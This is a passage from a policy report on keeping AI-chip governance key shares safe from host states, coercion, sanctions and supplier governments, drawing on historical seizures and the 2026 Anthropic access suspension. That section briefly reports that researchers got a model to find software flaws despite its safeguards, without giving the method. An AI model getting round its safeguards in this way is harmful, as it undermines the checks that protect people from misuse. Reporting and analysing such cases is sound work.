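A better agreement would treat the share and the site separately. A sudden departure from the Alexandria office would have caused disruption because the office had a large staff and did health work that mattered to Egypt. Erasing a share takes moments and harms nobody in the host country if enough other shares remain. The agreement could therefore state that erasing or removing a share is not a transfer of the site and needs no notice, while closing the site needs a year's notice. If the host wanted the custodian body to leave, it would also have to give notice, so that the body had time to set up a share elsewhere.

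This has partial precedents. The New York agreement lets the UN decide whether to move its headquarters. The International Court of Justice noted that agreements for temporary offices commonly end at short notice or when the work stops.

Officials with the right to erase key shares could also use it to block signatures. If signing needs three of five shares, erasing three would stop it. The custodian body's own rules should let staff at each site erase only the share held there, and only in defined emergencies. Otherwise, a director under pressure from one government could order erasures at several sites and do more damage than a hostile host state could.

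### What the host would want

A host state would have good reasons to object to a room that its firefighters and police could never enter. The agreement could presume the international body's consent to enter the building during a fire, but never to open the cabinet that holds the module. The module would erase its key share if anyone opened the cabinet without the right credentials. Firefighters could then protect the neighbours, and a state that falsely claimed there was a fire could block the use of the share but not copy it.

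Crime is a smaller problem. The OPCW must stop people from using its headquarters to avoid arrest, help the Dutch authorities administer justice and, like the UN, waive staff immunity in some cases. A custodian body could accept these duties as long as no waiver allowed the authorities to demand credentials or a signature. If the police needed to investigate a death in the vault, staff could move or erase the key share before letting them in.

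The host would also want to avoid blame for what the custodian body did. Under the OPCW agreement, hosting the headquarters does not in itself make the Netherlands internationally responsible for the organization's acts, and it bears the same responsibility as other member states. This clause would suit a key site, since a faulty signature could damage chips in dozens of countries. The agreement also lets people sue the OPCW in the Netherlands over a death or injury that it or its officials caused there. A custodian body could probably accept a similar exception. The OPCW's property remains immune from seizure and injunctions even then, so a bereaved family that won damages still could not get a court order affecting the module.

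An agreement could do little to reduce the host's risk of becoming a target. A country with a key share would attract spies, and perhaps saboteurs or missiles in a war, and it would have to pay for much of the protection. Large organizations bring their hosts jobs, conferences and prestige, but a vault with a few dozen staff would bring little of this, so the custodian body might have to pay for the guards. It could also point out that one share cannot sign anything alone, which makes each site less attractive to attack than a site with the whole key.

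A country that already hosts many organizations has another reason to be careful about what it promises. The Dutch agreements with the OPCW and the International Criminal Court both entitle the organization to any more favourable terms that the Netherlands later gives another international organization on comparable matters. If the Netherlands promised a custodian body that it would never impose secrecy orders, the other two could ask for the same promise. The custodian body might get stronger terms from a country with fewer existing commitments, but that country would also have a shorter record as a host.

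The most useful concession would probably be the right to end the agreement, which would give a government a lawful way to get rid of its share of the key if it changed its mind about hosting. The two Dutch agreements end only by mutual consent, which a government might refuse to accept for something as sensitive as a governance key. Egypt's terms require a year of negotiations and then two years' notice. They would place little burden on the custodian body, because it could divide the key again among other sites in that time.

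## Have host states respected the premises and property of international organizations?

As far as outsiders can tell, most host states have kept their promises to international organizations for decades. But some authorities have seized files, servers and whole buildings, with several of these seizures in the past three years, and legal rulings have rarely led to the quick return of what was taken.

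### The police commission in Vienna

Police officials from several countries founded the International Criminal Police Commission, the forerunner of Interpol, in Vienna in 1923. It held fourteen international meetings between then and 1938 (Deflem 2002). The commission collected fingerprints, photographs and other records of international criminals, and used offices provided by the Vienna police. It had no founding treaty, so Austria had never formally promised not to interfere with its files.

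Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. The Nazi authorities deposed the commission's president, Michael Skubl, took control, and moved the headquarters to Berlin in 1941, according to Interpol's *Our history*. The new headquarters was a villa in the suburb of Wannsee, linked to the German security police's telephone and teleprinter network. The files went to an office under the chief of the German criminal police. The commission's journal came to carry wanted notices for people who had forged baptism certificates and identity papers to help Jews escape.

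Foreign members were slow to react. The FBI joined in 1938, after the Nazi takeover, and did not break off contact until December 1941. Nazi control ended only with Germany's defeat. In 1946 the members elected new leaders and moved the headquarters to Paris.

A headquarters agreement with Austria would hardly have helped, because the government that signed it would have disappeared. The new rulers also wanted to keep the commission open because its name and files were useful to them. A state that captured a site holding keys might similarly keep it running and let staff at the other sites believe that nothing had changed.

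### The Palestinian mission in New York

The New York headquarters agreement requires the United States to let the UN's invitees reach the headquarters. These included the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), which became a UN observer in 1974 and kept an office in the city. In October 1986, members of Congress asked the State Department to close the PLO's American offices. When that failed, Congress passed the Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987, which banned them from 21 March 1988. The act's supporters attached it to a State Department funding bill without committee hearings.

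The UN argued that closing the mission would break the headquarters agreement and that the dispute had to go to arbitration. On 2 March 1988 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether the United States was obliged to arbitrate. On 11 March the US government told the UN that the Act required it to close the mission regardless of any obligations under the agreement. The court shortened its usual procedure and on 26 April, less than eight weeks after the request, gave its unanimous opinion that the United States had to arbitrate (*Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21*, 1988).

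The government did not do so, but on the day the Act took effect it had asked a federal court in New York for permission to close the mission and promised not to enforce the Act until the judge ruled. Judge Edmund Palmieri refused permission on 29 June. In his decision, reprinted in the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988), he held that he had no power to order the government to arbitrate, because that was a question of foreign policy, but that the Act did not apply to the mission. Under American law, a later statute overrides a treaty only if Congress clearly intends it to, and the Act never mentioned the headquarters agreement. The government announced on 29 August that it would not appeal.

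The mission stayed open throughout, partly because the government went to court before sending anyone to close it, and partly because the Act did not name the headquarters agreement. If Congress had added a sentence naming it, American courts would probably have upheld the closure, though it would still have breached international law. A custodian body would be better protected in a country such as the Netherlands, whose constitution gives certain treaty provisions priority over conflicting statutes.

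Later that year the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's leader, who wanted to address the General Assembly. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva in December so that he could speak, but a custodian body could not move a vault as easily.

### The inspectors' recordings in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, installs its own cameras in buildings owned by the states it monitors. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more monitoring than its basic treaty obligations required, including cameras in workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions.

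In February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring but agreed to let the cameras keep recording for up to three months. It would hold the recordings, hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions, and otherwise erase them. Iran and the IAEA extended the arrangement by a month. After it lapsed, they agreed in September that inspectors could service the cameras and replace the storage media, which would stay in Iran under joint seals. In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticized Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites, and Iran removed 27 cameras. The inspectors had still not seen the recordings, and the gap in monitoring left them unable to establish how many centrifuges Iran had made.

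Iran maintained that the extra monitoring was voluntary, so it is debatable whether this was a breach. But it may be the closest parallel to a key share. Iran could bargain with access to the agency's devices without breaking into them. Seals can show that someone has opened a device, but they do not help its owner recover it.

Inspectors' access became much worse after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites about 17 months later. More strikes on nuclear facilities followed in the war that began in February 2026. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran refused to continue discussing monitoring while it faced military threats. Iran's basic agreement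 on inspections, unlike the extra measures, is a binding treaty.

### UN offices and staff in Yemen

The Houthis, an armed movement, have controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014. Most governments do not recognize them as Yemen's government, but the UN treats them as the "de facto" authorities in Sanaa. As a UN member, Yemen must respect the organization's immunities, but the Houthis themselves never accepted that obligation.

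In June 2024 the Houthis detained 13 UN staff and dozens of people from other organizations in a wave of raids. On 3 August they sent a delegation to the UN human rights office in Sanaa and forced the Yemeni staff to hand over documents, furniture, vehicles and the keys to the building. UN News' *UN rights chief condemns storming of his office in Yemen's capital* (2024) reports that the UN's human rights chief demanded everything back and that the Houthis still controlled the premises.

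The raids became more frequent in 2025. On 31 August, three days after Israeli strikes on Sanaa killed their prime minister, the Houthis entered the premises of the World Food Programme and seized UN property. They detained at least 19 UN staff that day, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). An informed source told Human Rights Watch that interrogators had held many staff inside UN offices for several days.

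In October the Houthis raided a UN compound and detained 20 more people, 15 of them international staff. A UN official quoted in Al Jazeera's *Yemen’s Houthis detain 20 UN staff in latest raid* (2025) said they had confiscated all communication equipment, including computers, phones and servers. If the compound had held an HSM, they would presumably have taken that too, and its operators would have been in the same building.

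On 29 January 2026, Houthi forces entered at least six UN offices while no staff were present and removed most of the communications equipment and several vehicles. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Official* (2026) adds that the Houthis were also blocking humanitarian flights.

The UN has condemned each wave of detentions and suspended some of its work, with little success. In early November 2026 it was still asking where its staff were and whether they were well. By then two had died in detention, according to Xinhua's *UN calls for release of staffers detained by Houthis* (2026). The second, Mohammad el Shami, had reportedly been held since the June 2024 raids, and his family learned of his death weeks later. The Houthis still held around 70 UN personnel on 25 November, according to Xinhua's *Senior UN official calls for release of UN staff detained in Yemen* (2026).

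### The refugee agency's compound in East Jerusalem

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, says it has rented its headquarters in Sheikh Jarrah, East Jerusalem, from Jordan since 1952. Israel captured the area in 1967 and regards it as Israeli territory, while the International Court of Justice regards it as occupied. Israel joined the 1946 Convention on the UN's immunities in 1949, without reservations.

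Israel accuses UNRWA of employing members of Hamas, including some who took part in the attack of 7 October 2023. After an investigation, the UN dismissed nine employees in 2024 for possible involvement in the attack. On 28 October 2024, Israel's parliament passed two laws, one banning UNRWA from operating in what Israel considers its territory and the other forbidding Israeli officials to have contact with the agency.

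In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the world court for an opinion on Israel's obligations, and the court gave it on 22 October 2025 (International Court of Justice, 2025). By ten votes to one, the judges said that Israel had to respect the inviolability of UN premises, including UNRWA's, and that this duty continues during armed conflict. They thought the dismissal of some UNRWA staff did not show that the agency as a whole lacked neutrality. A state that suspects abuse of immunities must use the agreed procedures for settling disputes and may not act on its own assessment alone. If it is unclear whether a building is still UN premises, the UN's view prevails unless there are the most compelling reasons to reject it.

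Vice-President Julia Sebutinde, who voted against, thought her colleagues had given too little weight to Israel's security concerns and the realities of urban warfare. Völkerrechtsblog's *The UN in the Line of Fire* (2026) finds the reasoning largely sound but somewhat ambiguous on the inviolability of UN premises.

The opinion did not stop Israel from acting against UNRWA. On 8 December 2025, less than seven weeks later, police and city officials entered the compound, seized equipment and replaced the UN flag with an Israeli one. Officials said they had come over unpaid property taxes and to find out who was using the site. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations* describes what happened next. An amendment passed in late December removed UNRWA's immunities under Israeli law, allowed the state to seize particular sites, and provided for cutting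 off their water, electricity, fuel and communications. On 20 January 2026, bulldozers demolished most of the buildings in the compound. A week later, the authorities cut water and electricity to UNRWA facilities in the Shuafat refugee camp.

On 8 January, UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to Israel's prime minister, insisting that the UN Palestine refugee agency's compound in East Jerusalem was still inviolable. After Israel began demolishing the compound, the United Nations' *Condemning in ‘Strongest Terms’ Demolition of UN Palestine Refugee Agency Sheikh Jarrah* (2026) repeated the demand and called for the compound's return. Israel's foreign ministry replied that the site belonged to Israel and had no immunity, according to BalkanWeb's *Israeli bulldozers demolish buildings at UN headquarters in East Jerusalem*.

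Palestinian families and two rights groups had challenged the laws in Israel's Supreme Court. They withdrew the petition after the judges suggested it at a hearing on 3 August, so the court never ruled on whether the laws were valid. Adalah represented the petitioners, and its *Israeli Supreme Court Petition Against Anti-UNRWA Laws Withdrawn* (2026) says that the judges had signalled they were ready to endorse the laws. Later in August, Israel seized another UNRWA site, the Qalandiya training centre, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu cited the involvement of UNRWA employees in terrorism, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026).

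Part of the world court's opinion would help a custodian body less. The judges accepted that the UN needs a state's consent to be present on that state's own territory, and criticized Israel for acting as if occupied land were its own. A host with undisputed title to the land could therefore withdraw its consent more easily, after giving any notice its headquarters agreement required.

### A change of position in a New York courtroom

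The United States reinterpreted UNRWA's immunity without entering any of its premises. Victims of the October 2023 attack and their relatives had sued the agency and some of its officials in a federal court in New York, alleging that UNRWA had helped Hamas build its "terror infrastructure", partly with $1 billion that passed through a Manhattan bank account. In 2024 the Biden administration told the judge that UNRWA was immune.

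On 24 April 2025 the US Department of Justice (2025) wrote to the judge that the government had "reevaluated that position" and no longer considered the agency immune. It argued that the 1946 Convention did not cover this type of entity. Until then, American governments had consistently supported the UN's immunity in court, according to the law firm Debevoise's analysis, *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025).

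Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the lawsuit on 30 September, a little over five months after the letter. She held that UNRWA was immune because it was a subsidiary organ of the UN, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they would appeal.

The government only needed to argue that a particular body fell outside the Convention, without leaving the treaty or asking Congress to change the law. The judge was free to disagree, but judges in some countries are not. In Britain, for example, a minister's certificate is conclusive evidence of the facts that determine whether somebody has immunity. A custodian body's founding treaty should therefore name the body, its branches and its sites, and state that no host government may decide for itself whether they are covered.

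### Decades without a raid

Geneva has hosted international organizations since the League of Nations arrived in 1920, and about 40 now have offices there. Vienna has hosted the IAEA since 1957, and The Hague has hosted the International Court of Justice since 1946 and the OPCW since 1997. There seems to be no well-known case since 1945 in which Swiss, Austrian or Dutch police forced their way into such an organization's offices and took its property.

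Some host states have protected the organizations on their territory. In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next door, and expelled them. Complaints at the UN's seat in New York are usually more routine. A General Assembly committee has dealt with relations between the UN and the United States since 1971, and its usual topics include the security of missions, visas, unpaid debts, housing and parking.

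Dividing the number of raids by the number of organizations and years would not give a reliable annual risk. Nobody keeps a complete count of sites or breaches, and these breaches are well known because they were serious. Forty organizations in Geneva also can't be treated as independent tests of Swiss reliability, since one decision by the Swiss government could affect them all.

The public record may also be missing some breaches. Swiss intelligence did not disclose for more than 25 years that it knew Crypto AG's cipher machines were weak, and a host that secretly copied an organization's files would not disclose it either.

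A host's good record can also end abruptly because of events outside its control. When Germany invaded the Netherlands in 1940, the world court's predecessor had to move most of its staff from The Hague to Geneva. Vienna, where the 1938 takeover happened, became the seat of the IAEA less than 20 years later.

### What the breaches have in common

The cases differ in several ways that matter when choosing a host:

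| Case | War or occupation? | Contested territory? | Was the authority clearly bound by a treaty? | Security motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police commission, 1938 | Annexation, then war | Yes | No, there was no treaty | Control of police files |
| PLO mission, 1987–88 | No | No | Yes | Terrorism |
| Iranian recordings, 2021–22 | No, but attacks on nuclear sites | No | Partly, since Iran called the extra monitoring voluntary | Control of its nuclear programme |
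| UN offices in Sanaa, since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yemen was, but the Houthis had not accepted it themselves | Alleged spying |
| UNRWA in East Jerusalem, since 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Israel denied that the site was protected | Alleged links to Hamas |
| UNRWA in the New York court, 2025 | No | No | Yes, but the government denied that the treaty covered UNRWA | Alleged support for terrorism |

The outright seizures seem to be linked to war and contested territory. In Vienna, Sanaa and East Jerusalem, authorities whose right to rule was disputed took over buildings or equipment during a war or an occupation. The American and Iranian governments instead used lawsuits, statutes or bargaining. These are only a few cases, chosen because something went wrong, so the pattern might not hold elsewhere.

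The host state had some security motive in every case, but such a motive isn't enough to cause a raid. The United States suspected Soviet employees of the UN of spying throughout the Cold War, and it expelled people without raiding the headquarters. Treaty membership doesn't explain much either, because Israel had joined the Convention long before it demolished the compound.

### Would a host leave a governance key alone?

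A custodian body could avoid some of these dangers by refusing sites in contested territory, such as East Jerusalem, or where the recognized government does not control the police, such as Sanaa. A site that passed this test could still be caught in a later war, since Austria in 1930 or the Netherlands in 1935 might have looked like sensible choices.

The host of a governance key would also have a security motive to interfere, probably a stronger one than in any of these cases. Neither UNRWA's offices nor the PLO's mission could shut down Israeli or American computers, whereas a key that could stop a state's AI chips might affect its armed forces, its hospitals and much of its economy. The host's security concern would be real, and many of its citizens might share it. Geneva and Vienna have seen few such conflicts, but this is weak evidence that a host would leave a key alone, because the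 organizations there have rarely held anything their hosts badly needed.

The danger of interference would vary a lot between hosts. A country with few AI chips would have less to gain from interfering, although it might rent computing power abroad or face pressure from an ally with more at stake. A country with a large AI industry would have a direct interest in every new rule. Either host would be most tempted to interfere during a dispute over what the chips should be allowed to do, so even 50 uneventful years would provide little evidence of how it would behave during such a dispute.

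Courts would probably be too slow to help. If the firmware updates lasted three months, as in Aarne and Petrie's example, only one international ruling in these cases, the 1988 opinion, would have come before an update expired, and the United States did not follow it. The New York judge's ruling that kept the PLO's mission open came about 100 days after the lawsuit began. In the East Jerusalem case, the world court took about ten months to give its opinion, and the bulldozers arrived three months later.

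A stable host with independent courts would probably respect a key site in an ordinary year, and a good agreement would make interference more embarrassing and easier to challenge. But the custodian body should assume that it could lose any single site during a war or a serious dispute over the host's own chips. The host's actions would depend partly on whether the chips keep running without a signature. If they do, a host that dislikes a proposed rule could block its share of the signature. If they stop, blocking would also disable the host's own chips, so the host would have more reason to force the operators to sign an extension.

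## Can the holders be coerced without entering the vault?

A state does not need to enter a vault if it can coerce the people authorized to order the release of its contents. Honest guards and a friendly host country may still carry out such an order because the paperwork is correct. Between 1939 and 1942, Germany and the Soviet Union tried to obtain gold that other countries had placed abroad. Germany succeeded twice, and the Soviet Union mostly failed.

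### Czechoslovak gold in London

Czechoslovakia kept part of its gold at the Bank of England, out of Germany's reach. Some of it was in an account belonging to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, not the American export-control bureau with the same initials), which opened in Basel in 1930 to handle payments between countries and help central banks cooperate. The BIS had immunities under a treaty but no vault, so it kept its customers' gold with various central banks, according to its *Introductory note on the Bank for International Settlements, 1930-1945* (1997).

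German troops occupied Prague in March 1939. According to *The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler’s war machine* (2013), armed soldiers went to the Czechoslovak central bank and threatened to kill its directors unless they sent two transfer requests. The first was for the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes of gold in London to the account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The second was for the Bank of England to move almost 27 tonnes that it held in the Czechoslovak bank's own name to the BIS's account.

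The instruction from the BIS reached London on 21 March, and the Bank of England moved about £5.6 million of gold the same day. According to the Bank's own account of the war years, its officials were fairly sure whose gold it was and believed the Reichsbank would receive it, but considered this none of their business. By the end of the month the Reichsbank had disposed of all of it. The governor of the Bank of France suggested a joint protest to the BIS's president. Montagu Norman, the Bank of England's governor, declined because he thought it wrong and dangerous to influence the president's decisions for political reasons.

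The second request failed because the British government had frozen Czechoslovak assets. The government could not block the first, because a treaty bound Britain and 16 other governments to respect the BIS's immunities. In June the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the treaty barred Britain from even passing a new law to stop the Bank of England from obeying the BIS.

The directors had signed both requests under the same threat, for gold in the same city, but only the gold with international immunity was lost. Without that immunity, the host might have prevented the theft. A custodian body with very strong immunities would have the same weakness. Nobody outside could stop it from acting on a coerced order, so it would need its own way to detect one.

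When war broke out in September, the British government decided that the immunities did not fully bind it in wartime. It told the Bank of England to consult the Treasury before acting on any BIS order and to refuse orders that seemed likely to benefit the enemy. Norman objected that this contradicted everything the government had said in public. Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tonnes of gold in 1939 and 1940, according to Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*, and got back its share of what the Allies recovered only in 1982.

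### Baltic gold

In the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Their central banks, now under Soviet control, told the BIS to transfer their gold to the Soviet state bank. This time the BIS refused, apparently because it doubted that the people giving the orders still had the authority to give them. It also blocked the dividends it owed the three banks.

The BIS could have had similar doubts in 1939. On its history page, the BIS says the Czechoslovak order was given under duress "as it later transpired", but the French governor saw the danger within a day of the transfer. The criticism that followed may have made the bank more careful.

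Governments also refused Soviet requests for Baltic gold. By August 1940 Britain had prohibited the transfer of all Baltic assets, including gold, as a minister confirmed in Hansard's *HC Deb 13 August 1940 vol 117 c202* (1940). Lithuania had about 9.5 tonnes of gold abroad, roughly a third of it in London. The Bank of Lithuania says nearly all the countries concerned rejected the requests because they did not recognize the annexation.

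But a custodian with the power to refuse a suspicious order can also use that power for its own purposes, as the British government later did with the gold. The Prime Minister told Parliament that Britain had taken the gold's value into account in a 1968 settlement with the Soviet Union (Hansard, *HC Deb 06 December 1988 vol 143 c117W*, 1988). The gold was then sold to compensate British people who had lost property in the Baltic states. Lithuania reclaimed its holdings from the Bank of England in 1992, after regaining independence.

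### Belgian gold in French hands

Before the German invasion, Belgium entrusted 198 tonnes of gold to the Bank of France, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Belgian gold in the hands of foreigners*. The Belgians wanted it sent on to the United States, but in June 1940 the French navy took it to Dakar, in French West Africa.

*A Small Nation in the Turmoil of the Second World War* (Van der Wee and Verbreyt, 2009) describes how Germany got the gold from there. In September the German commissioner in Brussels, von Becker, asked the governor of the Belgian central bank, Georges Janssen, to request the gold's return. Janssen agreed, partly because he hoped to buy food with it. But in a second letter he wrote that the French could receive the request only after Germany accepted Belgium's right to use the gold freely. Von Becker sent copies of both letters to the French with that passage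 removed.

The Bank of France took the request as genuine. Von Becker represented the Belgian bank in negotiations with the French, who heard that Janssen was ill. Janssen discovered the trick in October, when his secretary visited the French bank and saw the doctored copy. The French bankers promised not to release the gold without his express request, and he refused to recognize the agreement that von Becker had signed for him.

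The Bank of France had questioned the order, though rather late. Germany then bypassed the bank by going to the French government, which had moved to Vichy after the defeat. In late November a German negotiator raised the possibility of lower occupation costs and the release of 150,000 French prisoners of war, and Vichy's ministers agreed to hand over the gold. The bank's board protested that it could act only on a voluntary request from the Belgians. The finance minister accepted the legal argument but said that greater interests were at stake, and the board gave in.

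Moving the gold took until May 1942 because it had to cross the Sahara and the Mediterranean, and the French were in no hurry. A coerced signature would take seconds, so reluctant officials would have no chance to delay.

The slow journey gave the Belgians time to react. In January 1941 Janssen's secretary sent a telegram from Toulouse to a Belgian colleague in New York, describing the gold's route as the travels of the "Jaunet" family. The colleague understood and within days went to court in New York to claim French gold as compensation. France eventually repaid Belgium in full. Key officers would also need a way to warn other sites with a message that looks harmless to whoever is coercing them.

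### Valid orders and free custodians

The three cases differ in whether the bank holding the gold questioned the order, and in whether it was free to act on its doubts:

| Gold | Who was behind the order? | Did the bank question it? | Was the bank free to refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak, 1939 | German occupiers, through the bank's own directors | No | Yes | Transferred the same day |
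| Baltic, 1940 | The Soviet government, through banks it had taken over | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Belgian, 1940–42 | German officials, through a doctored letter and then the Vichy government | Yes, after first accepting it | No | Surrendered |

Like the Bank of England in March 1939, a hardware security module checks that an order is valid, but not why it was given. People must raise any doubts before enough of them insert their cards to authorize it. The custodian body's rules could, for example, treat instructions from an occupied or overthrown government as invalid and require officers at different sites to speak to each other before they sign.

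An officer who disliked a new rule could abuse the right to question orders, blocking the rule by claiming to suspect coercion. A compromise would be to let any site delay a new rule by perhaps two weeks, after which the member states' representatives would decide. If each update were valid for three months, the chips could usually keep running during the delay. An update close to its expiry date would run out first, so sites should not be able to delay an extension of the existing rules.

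No procedure would have saved the Belgian gold once the French government had decided to give it up. The Bank of France was a national institution in a defeated country, and its governor owed his recent appointment to the finance minister who overruled the board. Officers who sign for a custodian body should not depend on the host government for their jobs, though other governments can still put pressure on them.

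### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a strong headquarters agreement, but it binds the Netherlands and not the United States, which has never joined the court. On 6 February 2025 President Trump issued an executive order authorizing sanctions on the court's officials, accusing the court of "illegal and unfounded actions" against the United States and Israel. Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor, was the first official on the list.

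In May 2025, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, according to the court's staff, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Banks in Britain, his home country, had blocked his accounts, although the sanctions were American. The court's American employees had reportedly been warned they could be arrested if they travelled home. Contractors and non-governmental organizations cut back their work for the court because they feared the US authorities would target them too, according to an extract from the same report quoted in *The International Criminal Court’s chief prosecutor has lost access to his email* (Belshaw).

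Microsoft disputes part of this. Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the "sanctioned official" being disconnected, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. Both claims can be true, since the court could keep its service while one official lost his account.

It is less clear who decided to turn off Khan's email. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a senior Microsoft lawyer, told a committee of the British Parliament that the court had made the decision, not Microsoft (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The company has since asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. For someone planning a key site, it hardly matters who decided, because the sanctions made it risky for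 an American company to keep serving one of the court's most senior officials, and he lost the service.

The sanctions later spread to the judges, beginning with four in June 2025. *Life under sanctions*, a 2026 article on the justice news site JusticeInfo, describes their effects and the court's dependence on American technology. By the end of October 2025, the court was preparing to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025), a comment published by the University of Reading, described this as an important change. The new software reduces one dependency but does not restore bank accounts closed because of the sanctions.

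### Officers, banks and communications at a key site

A custodian body would be vulnerable to the same kinds of pressure, and its officers would probably be fewer and easier to identify than the court's 900 or so staff. An officer who works safely in Geneva may still have parents, a house or a pension in their home country, and a government that wants a signature can threaten any of these without sending anyone to Switzerland.

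Nationality rules can limit what a state gains by coercing its nationals. In the earlier example, a module needs three of seven officers' cards. If no more than two officers come from any one state, that state cannot activate the module through its own citizens. It also cannot block activation by calling them home, because five officers would remain. The rule would have to count dual nationals and people with close family in the country, which would make recruitment harder and somewhat intrusive. It would not stop a state from threatening foreign officers with sanctions.

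Sanctions are better suited to blocking than to forging. An officer who loses a bank card or phone contract to sanctions can still insert a smart card, but may well resign, and a replacement must be willing to accept the same treatment. The custodian body could pay salaries in local currency through the host state's central bank and promise to support sanctioned officers. Khan's experience with his British bank accounts suggests that commercial banks can't be relied on for this, because most need access to the American financial system more than they need any one customer.

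The modules could work without any cloud service, but the people who operate them would still need email to arrange a signing, a telephone network to check that an order is genuine, and perhaps an airline to reach the vault. If one company supplied email to every site, its home government could disrupt all of them with a single order. The custodian body should therefore run its own mail servers, lease lines from more than one telecoms company, and have officers practise signing with files carried by courier. This would cost more than a standard subscription, but the court has had to make a similar change in the middle of a crisis.

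### The companies that make the modules

Several of the best-known makers of hardware security modules are based in the United States, France or Germany. These countries control exports of cryptographic equipment, although they let most commercial products through. An agreement with the host can't oblige the maker's home state to allow the export. If that state refused, the modules already in the vaults would keep working, but the custodian body would have no spares or repairs, and the sites would fail one by one over several years.

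Secrecy laws can also hide coercion. In early 2025 the British government reportedly issued a secret order requiring Apple to provide access to its customers' encrypted backups. Apple could not legally confirm that the order existed, but it withdrew its strongest backup encryption from new users in Britain. A module maker that received a secret order might have no product to withdraw, and its customers might never find out about the order.

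Such an order could be very effective, because modules normally accept new firmware only if their maker has signed it. A government could make the maker use its signing key to approve a version that leaks key shares. The custodian body could refuse to install firmware its own experts had not examined, and could insist on modules that erase their contents when the firmware changes without the officers' approval. The body would then be slower to fix real security flaws. Buying from makers in several countries would also prevent any single government from using such an order against every module.

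### What the chip designer's government could do

All of these precautions protect the private key, but a government with authority over the company that designs the chips could bypass that key. It could order the company to put a different public key in next year's chips, or to ship them with firmware that does not check for a signature. The custodian body's key shares would still be secure, but they would give it no control over the new chips.

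At present this mainly concerns the United States, because Nvidia and its main competitors are American. Taiwan, where most of their advanced chips are made, could also interfere. China might gain the same power over its own designers' chips.

Chips already in use would be harder to change, provided they accept only firmware signed by the custodian body. But if the chip designer had kept a second key for repairs or emergencies, its government could order the company to use it, and every existing chip would be exposed. A treaty should forbid such keys, and inspectors would have to check that none exist.

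Even without a second key, control of existing chips might not be worth much for long. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year and none were retired, chips made after the switch would make up half the total after one year and three quarters after two.

The other states could detect a crude substitution by buying a few new chips and testing whether they accept the custodian body's signature. A hidden extra key would be much harder to find. The international factory oversight that Aarne and Petrie expect therefore seems at least as important as the choice of vault, although it can only reveal a breach, not make a government keep supplying chips.

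The US government already decides where many advanced chips may go, and it can change the rules quickly. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted sales to data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and required new licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. It issued the rule without the usual notice and public comment, and gave companies with pending or ongoing sales 90 days to get the licences.

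### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

A stronger example of pressure through a supplier involves AI models rather than chips. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the directive cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

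Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. It also asked Amazon's cloud service to cut off "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, says the order used the Commerce Department's export controls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

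The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic argued that weaker models could find the same flaws, but it complied with the order. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to block the technique. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to some future models and computing power for research. It presented these promises partly as a continuation of earlier work, so it is hard to tell how much the order influenced them. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

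The American government thus cut off users around the world within hours, over the supplier's objections and without touching a computer outside the country. It could do this because the models ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. A purchased chip does not normally depend on its maker in this way. Firmware that expires would make the chip similarly dependent on the custodian body, which would have to sign the renewal.

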